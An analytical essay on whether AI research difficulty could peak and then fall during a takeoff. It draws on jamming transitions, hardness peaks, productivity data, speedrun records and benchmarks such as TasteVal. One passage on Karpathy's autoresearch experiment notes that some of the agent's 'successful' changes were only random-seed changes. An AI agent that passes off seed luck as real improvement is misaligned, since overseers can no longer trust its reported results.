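A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, treated each example as a condition: the network has to put it in the right one of two classes, and by a certain margin. The number of examples per parameter is then the constraint density. ("Jamming" is what happens to grains or other particles when they are packed so densely that they can no longer avoid touching.)

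Geiger and colleagues trained networks of about 8,000 parameters on random inputs with random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. With fewer than 2.8 examples per parameter, training satisfied every condition. With more than 2.9, it never did, and the number of unmet conditions jumped from zero to about 0.75 per parameter, or about 6,000. Between these values, the runs had not settled after ten million steps. The researchers think this is the slowdown that usually occurs near critical points.

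Training time therefore seems to peak at the threshold, although the experiment does not show how high the peak is. Past the threshold, the pattern resembles that of random 3-SAT. Networks with more than 2.9 examples per parameter settle sooner, but they leave thousands of conditions unmet.

The physicists also have an argument for why training is easy on the near side. Training moves downhill on the total error, so it can get stuck only where every direction leads up. About half of the directions would lead down if nothing blocked them. Kinks in the network's formula block nearly half of these, and each unmet condition can block at most one more. A network with N parameters can therefore get stuck only if at least about N/4 conditions are unmet, which is impossible with fewer than N/4 examples. The argument depends on unproved assumptions, and its bound is very conservative, since the measured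 threshold is more than ten times higher.

In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) studied a different peak, in the errors that trained networks make on new data. They trained networks on up to 50,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. As the networks got larger, the error on new images fell, rose to a sharp peak at the threshold, then slowly fell again. This pattern is now known as double descent. A network at the threshold can only just fit its training examples, and the contorted formula it uses to fit them works badly on new images.

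A peak in test error would look rather like a peak in recalcitrance to a developer who enlarged a network step by step. Extra parameters would lower the error, then raise it, then lower it again. But the developer could easily avoid the peak. It disappeared when Spigler and colleagues took each network at the point in training where it did best on new images. The developer could also skip the network sizes near the peak. The largest networks finished training in fewer steps because they soon fitted every training image.

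More recent work measures data and capacity in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Double descent began when the information in the training data exceeded the model's capacity. Capacity per parameter varies, however, and Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small networks of a related design.

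Song and Ye also timed how long their networks took to memorise random answers. If f is the information to be memorised as a share of the network's capacity, then

passes through the data ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f)

They fitted this formula to values of f from about 0.02 to 0.51, so it describes only the approach to the threshold. Suppose a network starts with half its capacity in use, and each pass takes computation in proportion to the network's size. Enlarging the network then has the following effect:

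| Size of network | Share of capacity in use | Passes needed | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3,100 | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 190 | 12% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 48 | 6% |
| 8 | 6.25% | 24 | 6% |
| 16 | 3.1% | 17 | 9% |

Adding parameters therefore avoids the peak, and at first it also reduces computation. A network four times as large completes the same task with about a sixteenth of the computation. Total computation is lowest when the data fill about 9 per cent of the network's capacity. In larger networks, each pass takes more computation and the number of passes hardly falls.

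Developers of large language models, by contrast, typically train on more text than their models can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that. Even if the text could be compressed tenfold, it would be about 200 times the model's capacity. Even then, the developer would need well over a trillion parameters to reach the loosely constrained side.

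Such a model can still be trained because it only has to get better at predicting text on average, not reproduce every text. No threshold makes that improvement impossible. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. It also warns that parameter count may be a poor measure of a network's complexity.

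Neural network training thus has constraints, a measurable density and a threshold with a slowdown, which is more than anyone has shown for AI research as a whole. But if the 8-billion-parameter model is typical, the third premise fails, because language models have been improving far above the threshold without having to cross it. The slowdown also concerns only the length of one training run, whereas recalcitrance includes the research into what to train.

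### Random problems and structured ones

The jamming threshold of 2.8 examples per parameter applies to random data, but real data have regularities that a network can exploit. Spigler and colleagues found that a network needs far fewer parameters to fit handwritten digits than to fit the same number of random examples. The number of parameters needed also seems to grow more slowly than the number of images. Song and Ye saw something similar with modular division, in which whole numbers wrap around as on a clock. The smallest networks that mastered it often had slightly too few parameters to memorise the training answers, so they must have found a more compact solution.

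Structure can therefore move a threshold a long way, but it does not always remove the peak. Cohen and Beck (2017), in *Problem Difficulty and the Phase Transition in Heuristic Search*, studied a program that always explores the position that looks closest to its goal. In an abstract model, the hardest problems for this program were near the point where problems stop having solutions. Several well-known puzzles behaved like the model, including the Towers of Hanoi and the pancake problem (sorting a stack by flipping the top part of it), though the sliding puzzle deviated from it.

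Researchers can average over many separate instances of these puzzles, but AI research is a single sequence of problems, each of which depends on how people solved the earlier ones. Even if we could measure the constraint density of the next problem, we would learn little about how hard it is. Gent and Walsh found that a single problem can be thousands of times harder than a typical one of the same density.

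A defender could reasonably answer that averages do apply to the thousands of small problems involved in every AI advance, such as speeding up one calculation or choosing one mixture of data. But a team with thousands of problems to choose from can skip the hard ones. Suppose nine in ten problems take 100 days, the rest take one, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. A team that finishes every problem it starts needs about 90 days per solution, while a team that drops any problem it hasn't solved after a day needs ten on average.

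So average hardness is informative when there are many problems, but that is also when a peak in the average matters least. The peak would matter most if every route to better AI required solving the same few hard problems, and an average over random instances would then be a poor guide to how hard those problems are.

### Better search methods

In the constraint-problem experiments, the solver stays the same while the problems change, whereas in a takeoff the solver improves too. A better method can remove a hardness peak completely, as one does for XORSAT, but that method relies on a special regularity in XORSAT problems.

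Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg described a more general effect in 1987, in one of the first studies of phase transitions in AI. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out their model. A program looks for one particular path through a branching tree. At each step it has b options, and a rule of thumb discards each wrong one with probability 1 − p. The average number of options that survive at each step down a wrong path is

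z = b × p

If z is below 1, wrong paths soon die out. The program wastes about 1/(1 − z) steps on each, and its total work grows in proportion to the depth of the tree. If z is above 1, wrong paths multiply and the work grows exponentially. With ten options per step and a path of 100 steps, the formulas give:

| Wrong options discarded | Positions explored, on average |
|---|---|
| 88% | 1.1 billion |
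| 89% | 680,000 |
| 90% | 2,300 |
| 91% | 460 |
| 92% | 270 |

The work keeps falling as the rule of thumb improves, with one sharp drop along the way. If AI research is like this, better research taste could at some point abruptly reduce the work required, without research getting harder just before. Taste seems to be improving. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

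The model could still produce a peak in difficulty if the number of options also grew. With 20 options per step instead of ten, the program has to discard 95 per cent of the wrong ones, instead of 90, to keep z at 1. If the number of options grew faster than taste improved, and taste later caught up, search would get much harder and then much easier. But neither quantity is constraint density, and nobody seems to have estimated either for AI research.

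Others have applied phase transitions to AI progress more loosely. *Intelligence is not Artificial* recommends Huberman and Hogg's approach over the idea of a singularity for thinking about large-scale computation. It describes a hypothetical series of transitions in which machines progress from arithmetic to pattern recognition to higher faculties, but such a series doesn't show which stage is hardest.

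*Over the Edge of Chaos?* (2024) proposes critical points beyond which more complexity stops making AI systems more capable, and their performance levels off or becomes unstable. It supports this with a simulation of systems that start to behave erratically after crossing such a point. The simulation is useful for testing whether the change could be detected, but the critical point is built into it, so it is not evidence that real systems have one. It also doesn't suggest that progress would get easier past that point.

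### Complexity arguments against a fast takeoff

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will run away, although Walsh expects it to exceed ours. None of the six involves a hardness peak, even though Walsh had been publishing on hardness peaks since at least 1994 and was as well placed as anyone to argue from them to takeoff.

Two of Walsh's arguments concern rising difficulty. The first is diminishing returns. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, intelligence may never more than double, however many generations there are. The second is that even exponential growth in computing cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster. Walsh concedes that complexity results are mostly about the worst case and that AI largely relies on heuristics, but he thinks the quality of heuristics has fundamental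 limits too. He does not discuss results about typical difficulty, which would have been relevant here. This omission is only weak evidence against the argument from constraint problems, since the paper is short and covers many topics.

Walsh's "meta-intelligence" argument has held up less well. He wrote that deep learning had improved speech recognition but not deep learning itself, which people still had to improve. Anthropic now reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

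Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers all six arguments and leans towards expecting a singularity. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also collects replies, including that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person and might represent its knowledge better. These replies address whether growth would run away and do not settle the shape of the difficulty curve.

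In a numerical complexity argument, the writer Ramez Naam assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then manage a design twice as difficult, which would be a mind about 1.41 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. That is only about 70 per cent of the AI's own intelligence, so Naam concludes that the process fizzles out.

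Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, creating a successor of equal intelligence with almost no effort. If we extend this argument and assume that the AI keeps what it already has and only has to work on the improvement, going from intelligence I to slightly above it has a recalcitrance of 2I. Recalcitrance is then proportional to intelligence under Naam's own assumption, so intelligence grows at a constant speed, as in Benthall's model, and neither explodes nor fizzles out.

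Gwern's wider reply is a list of ways in which real problem-solvers avoid the limits that complexity theory describes. Not all of them would work against a hardness peak:

- Typical problems are often much easier than the worst ones. Programs have solved travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities exactly. This is a good answer to Walsh and Naam, but a hardness peak already concerns typical problems.
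- An approximate answer may be good enough. For a tour of 1.9 million cities, a program got within 0.05 per cent of the optimum. This does help against a peak, at least if developers don't need the last fraction of a per cent.
- One can use more computing power. Near the satisfiability threshold this achieves little with a slow method. By Mu and Hoos's measurements, a thousand times as much computing power would let the solver kcnfs handle only about 200 more variables.
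- Small advantages can have large effects. A chess engine that wins 94 per cent of its games against the best human player would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Slow progress could therefore still change the world, but it would still be slow.

In the forum discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI*, one commenter defends complexity theory as a rough guide to how hard problems are, especially for average cases and approximate answers. The commenter argues that sorting a list takes few steps, which is good evidence that it is easy, while simulating quantum mechanics takes very many, which is good evidence that it is hard. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues instead that the theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. The commenter seems closer to the truth, but average-case results are informative if one knows how the instances arise, and nobody knows this for AI research.

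### Other reasons for uneven difficulty

If AI research did slow down and later speed up, a peak in search difficulty would be only one possible cause. Another is Bostrom's missing insight, a single component without which research stalls.

Progress may also seem to stall and recover because the bottleneck moves from one task to another. Suppose a project needs 50 days of coding and 50 days of experiments. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days instead of 100. Making coding ten times faster again saves only another 4.5 days. If AI then learns to choose experiments so well that half are unnecessary, the project takes 25.5 days. The three improvements speed up research by 82, 9 and 98 per cent, though no problem has become harder and then easier.

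*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several possible bottlenecks of this kind. Training runs can take three months or more. Experiments may also need more compute as the largest models grow. If this need grew in proportion to the models, the limited data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion would be impossible.

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model gives a further explanation, that agents have run out of improvements within their reach. These causes differ in what would end the slow stretch and in what researchers would notice during it:

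| Cause of the slow stretch | What would end it | What researchers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint peak | Loosening a requirement, or finding a better search method | Many designs that meet almost every requirement, and worse delays for designs with more interacting parts |
| A missing component | One discovery | The discovery helps everyone who adopts it, with the same requirements as before |
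| A shifting bottleneck | More of the scarce input, or less need for it | Work piles up at one stage while other stages have capacity to spare |
| Agents that have run out of easy improvements | A more capable agent | Human researchers still make progress at about their usual rate |

Developers could test for a constraint peak by slightly loosening a requirement unrelated to the scarce inputs of research, such as the finished system's maximum response time. Near a threshold, this should make a large difference, as small reductions in tightness did in Prosser's problems. It would not help if research were held up by a missing component or by experiments that had yet to finish.

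## What the record of AI research shows about changing difficulty

If AI research had already passed through a peak in recalcitrance, each unit of effort would have produced less and less progress for a while, and then more again. Finding this pattern in historical data requires a measure of progress with enough data points to show both the slowdown and the recovery, a measure of effort over the same period, and a consistent scale. Most of the data behind takeoff forecasts lack at least one of these.

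Switching benchmarks can create an apparent peak in difficulty where none exists. Suppose a system's odds of solving a typical benchmark task double every month. Its score rises from 50 per cent to 67, 80, 89 and 94 per cent, so the monthly gain shrinks from 17 points to 5. Researchers then switch to a harder benchmark, where the same system scores 20 per cent. Over the next two months its score rises to 33 and then 50 per cent, gaining 13 points and then 17. Judged by monthly gains, progress would seem to have got harder and then easier. Such switches may become more common, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

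A temporary surge in effort can have the same effect. Under the Jones law with a λ of 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress only four times as fast, so progress per researcher falls by 60 per cent. It recovers when the extra researchers leave, even if the difficulty never changed.

### Research productivity since the 1930s

The best-known evidence that research gets steadily harder comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. For the whole US economy, it uses the growth rate of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Between the 1930s and the years after 2000, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold and growth slowed by a factor of almost two, so research productivity fell 41-fold.

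Narrower fields look similar. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms in a separate sample. All these figures measure improvement in percentage terms, and Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

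The national figures contain one reversal. In the 1990s, growth rebounded by more than research effort increased, so research productivity rose slightly from its 1980s level before falling again. This is technically a peak in recalcitrance, but it is tiny compared with the overall decline, and total factor productivity also changes when workers and capital move between firms, regardless of how hard research is. National averages could also hide much larger peaks. If ten industries each went through one very hard decade, each at a different time, the average would hardly move.

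The chip data are a better test, because they follow one technology on one scale. At constant research effort, a tenfold peak in difficulty that lasted for one doubling of density would have stretched that doubling from two years to twenty, and no doubling took anywhere near that long. Extra effort could have masked such a peak only if chip companies had increased their research at least tenfold for a couple of years and then cut it back, but the recorded 18-fold increase took more than four decades. A peak of 20 or 30 per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

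The 41-fold figure makes the increase in research difficulty look much more certain than it is. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the Jones law to annual US data from the same economists. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for estimating λ and β separately. The fit could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on progress.

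The estimated increase in difficulty depends on λ. If λ is 1, the 23-fold rise in effort should have made growth 23 times as fast, and difficulty must have risen 41-fold to cancel it. If λ is 0.6, the extra effort should have made growth only 6.6 times as fast, and difficulty rose about 12-fold. If λ is zero, difficulty rose by less than a factor of two. The national data fit a steady rise in difficulty, but they are weak evidence of how large that rise was.

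### A chess engine and four averages

Erdil and colleagues also studied software, which is closer to AI research. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. They measured effort by the number of tests per day. They measured progress by converting gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in computing speed, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of speed. This gave them 255 data points between 2013 and 2024.

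The best fit had λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which put the returns to research, r, at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort also gives r, but only if progress has settled into a steady relation with effort. For Stockfish, this method would give an r of 2.4, because efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. On the fitted values, however, 23 per cent growth in tests can sustain only about 19 per cent growth in efficiency, so Stockfish was improving much faster than it could in the long run.

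Apart from small fluctuations around a rising trend, the series has one conspicuous change in slope, a jump in efficiency in 2020, when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. This large gain took very few tests, so it marks a trough in recalcitrance. Recalcitrance would have peaked before the jump only if gains per test had first dwindled. The fitted model cannot be used to check whether they did, because it has one positive β for the whole period. Difficulty therefore always rises in the model, and the jump counts as unusually good luck.

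The jump also shows how easily a measure of effort can miss relevant work. Neural networks came out of decades of research by people who never ran a test for Stockfish. Chess programming looked suddenly easier only because the measure didn't include that research.

We can still rule out a tall, wide peak in difficulty. At 55 per cent a year, efficiency doubles in around a year and a half. If one doubling had been ten times as hard as usual, it would have taken over a decade at constant effort, which is longer than the whole record. Even with the growth in testing, that doubling would have taken up most of the period, and the trend would have been flat instead of rising.

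For four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had much less to go on:

| Area | Median r | 90% range | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Efficiency doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Efficiency doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 |
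| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Efficiency doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 |

All four medians are above 1, the level at which fully automated research would accelerate. But each estimate combines a single average growth rate with counts of people publishing in the field and broad prior assumptions about the constants. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, acknowledges that such averages contain no information about fluctuations along the way.

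Linear programming methods, for example, became nine times as fast in 20 years. They could have improved by a steady 12 per cent a year, or they could have tripled in speed in the first two years, stayed the same for sixteen, and tripled again in the last two. If effort was steady, the second history includes a very large peak in recalcitrance, but both histories have the same average rate of improvement and therefore give the same estimate of r.

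SAT solvers' progress would have been especially interesting to check for a peak, because researchers found hardness peaks in the problems these solvers work on. But the figure for their progress is the crudest of the four. It combines a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling for hardware.

Newer estimates still have this problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. It calculates that, if r stayed in this range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A peak in difficulty is one of the things that would take r out of this range.

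### Two kinds of progress

Using a single value of r also assumes that better AI researchers and more numerous ones are interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. In this model, a software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If AI gains no new capabilities, research is eventually held up by the tasks humans still have to do, while new capabilities without better efficiency leave a fixed number of chips to cover more and more tasks.

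Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. Efficiency has recently grown at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year, and research staff at 0.86. This gives efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli used the growth of AI time horizons and estimated that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs humans. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

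Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of simulations, and uncertainty about its growth rate mattered more than all the other inputs combined.

These estimates cannot reveal a peak either, because they assume constant growth rates over the historical period and a constant relation between the level of technology and both kinds of progress. But the model does suggest how a peak could go unnoticed. Suppose the available computing power supplies nine times as much research labour as the human staff. Once AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, learning to do more adds nothing until efficiency improves, because the same chips would only be spread over more tasks. Automating new tasks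 could then become very hard for a time without changing the overall pace of research. Finding such a peak would require measuring capability and efficiency separately.

### Records of individual improvements

Some projects have kept much finer records. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the public contest to train a small language model quickly, the target performance never changes, so every record is on the same scale. The dates and times that Cunningham and Shetty give for some of the 77 records show large changes of pace:

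| Period | Training time | Doublings of speed | Doublings per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to October 2024 | 45 to 31.4 minutes | 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| October to November 2024 | 31.4 to 7.2 minutes | 2.1 | at least 1 |
| November 2024 to April 2026 | 7.2 to 1.4 minutes | 2.4 | about 0.14 |

Progress was slow, then very fast, then slow again. If effort had been constant, this would mean that recalcitrance fell roughly tenfold and then rose again. But effort was probably not constant. Muon's success in October may have attracted more entrants, and the records do not include the hours that people spent on them.

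The sizes of the individual gains don't solve this problem. Muon's 21 per cent saving took original research. Entrants saved 32 per cent by combining several known techniques and 30 per cent by adopting one called FlexAttention. Upgrading a software library saved 8 per cent, as much as a new arrangement of the network's connections. A library upgrade might take an afternoon and an original method might take months, so effort per percentage point could vary a hundredfold between neighbouring records. Comparing difficulty at different stages of the contest would require knowing the hours spent on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

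Karpathy's autoresearch experiment comes closer, because the agent's attempts are a natural unit of effort. The agent made about 700 attempts in about two days, each a training run of about five minutes. Roughly one in 35 succeeded, with an average gain of around half a per cent.

In the random landscape that Kauffman and Levin analysed, each improvement typically takes 2.7 times as long to find as the one before, so 700 attempts produce about six improvements on the starting point. The agent found about 20, even though people had already tuned the program it started from. Difficulty therefore seems to have risen much more slowly than in blind search, presumably because the improvements were small and could be added together. Some of them may not have been real, though, since Cunningham and Shetty mention that the agent's successful changes included changing the random seed, the number that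 fixes the chance elements of a training run.

A log of all 700 attempts could in principle show a peak in difficulty, but 20 successes are too few to make it convincing. If we divided the attempts into seven blocks of 100, each would contain about three successes on average. An empty block between two blocks with successes would look like a peak, but there would be about a 30 per cent chance of at least one empty block even if difficulty never changed.

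Cunningham and Shetty cite many reports of agents running out of easy improvements. If a stronger model then restarted progress, the slowdown and recovery would fit the pattern expected when research gets harder and then easier, but they wouldn't show that the research itself had become easier, because the model doing it would have changed.

### Faster progress and greater effort

METR's assessment of Anthropic, the most direct evidence from a leading company, found that models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica, METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

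In Bostrom's equation, progress doubles if optimization power doubles and recalcitrance stays the same. It also doubles if power quadruples while recalcitrance doubles, or if power is constant and recalcitrance halves. Research has become easier only in the last case. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to help from AI, which is an increase in power. Nobody can calculate how recalcitrance has changed without an estimate of how much total power has increased.

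Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more computing power for experiments, so the company has a strong reason to buy more. The argument uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If effective labour and research compute both double, labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46 and compute by a factor of 1.37, for a combined factor of 2. On this accounting, AI's direct share of the acceleration falls from 80 per cent to less than half. Both explanations involve more effort, so neither gives reason to think that recalcitrance fell.

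A company could also meet the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy while its research was getting harder every month. As Cotra explains, Anthropic meets the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's range is also too wide to show whether recalcitrance rose or fell. If optimization power had exactly doubled, progress 1.1 times as fast would mean that recalcitrance had risen by about 80 per cent, while progress 2.9 times as fast would mean that it had fallen by about 30 per cent. The headline figure also compares only two periods, the earlier of which Mowshowitz gives as March 2024 to October 2025. Identifying a peak requires at least three periods, with the hardest in the middle. METR may have seen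 more detailed evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the team found informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures one part of optimization power by testing how well AI systems choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems, with up to 40 hours on one GPU for each attempt. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for all models, ran the experiments. Human experts worked under the same conditions.

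If the best expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared only final scores, they found no significant acceleration. Scores relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

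The same attempts by the same models therefore show a sharp acceleration on one scale and steady growth on the other. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each extra tenth of the expert's final score takes twice as much computing. A model that goes from a quarter of the expert's score to half of it, and then to all of it, has doubled its score twice. In computing terms, the first step is worth two and a half doublings and the second is worth five. (The real change was more abrupt than this, so the scale may not be the whole explanation.)

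The choice of scale greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent, though they call this a naive extrapolation. Neither scale measures recalcitrance, because the benchmark does not record how much effort companies spent making each new model better at research.

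TasteVal contains a hint that AI research may get harder. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI system to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Many followed known recipes, others combined or modified published methods, and none contained a structurally new component. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that progress may slow if further gains require such new ideas. This would make research harder, but it gives no particular reason to expect research to become easier again afterwards. The human experts' submissions contained no structurally new components either, so a budget of 40 GPU-hours may be too small for anyone to need one.

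### Experiments that could find a peak

Existing data are probably not enough to determine how returns to AI research behave, but controlled experiments could provide better evidence. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Another is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A third is to separate the gains due to better data from those due to better algorithms.

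All of these would improve estimates of r, but none would reveal a peak in recalcitrance unless the researchers repeated it at several levels of progress. They could do this with saved versions of a single program, from crude to highly optimized. The same AI agent, with its abilities frozen, would start from each version with the same budget. If recalcitrance had a peak, the agent would make good progress from early versions, little from middle ones, and more again from later ones.

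With a setup like Karpathy's, one run from each version would not be enough. If a typical run produced 20 successes and a run from a difficult version produced 10, the difference could be due to chance. Ten runs from each would produce about 200 and 100 successes, a difference too large to be due to chance. Testing ten versions this way would take 100 two-day runs, or 4,800 GPU-hours. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the computing would cost about $12,000, plus the cost of running the agent.

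The program's history should not be public. An agent that had seen the nanoGPT records during training might remember the next improvement, which would make a hard step look easy. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret for a similar reason. Repeating the experiment with a different agent and with people would also help. If only one of them slowed down at a particular version, the obstacle would lie in that searcher's methods, and developers could avoid it by using a different searcher.

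TasteVal's records might be an easier place to start. They cover more than 900 attempts by AI systems, with scores on a fixed scale and the GPU time used to reach them. For each task, one could plot the time needed for each further gain against the score already reached. Individual attempts will often stall and recover by luck, but if most attempts on a task slowed down at about the same score and sped up beyond it, that would be good evidence of a peak in difficulty for that task. Better models might also get past such a peak more easily. Only 21 per cent of attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5 still improved after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43 per cent for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1.

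A peak in a small task would not establish one in frontier research, which takes far more computing and many more people. Finding a peak there would require companies to publish better records. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that governments consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers. To reveal a peak, the reports would also need to include progress on a fixed set of tasks and to appear frequently, because annual figures would average a hard stretch of three months together with the recovery.
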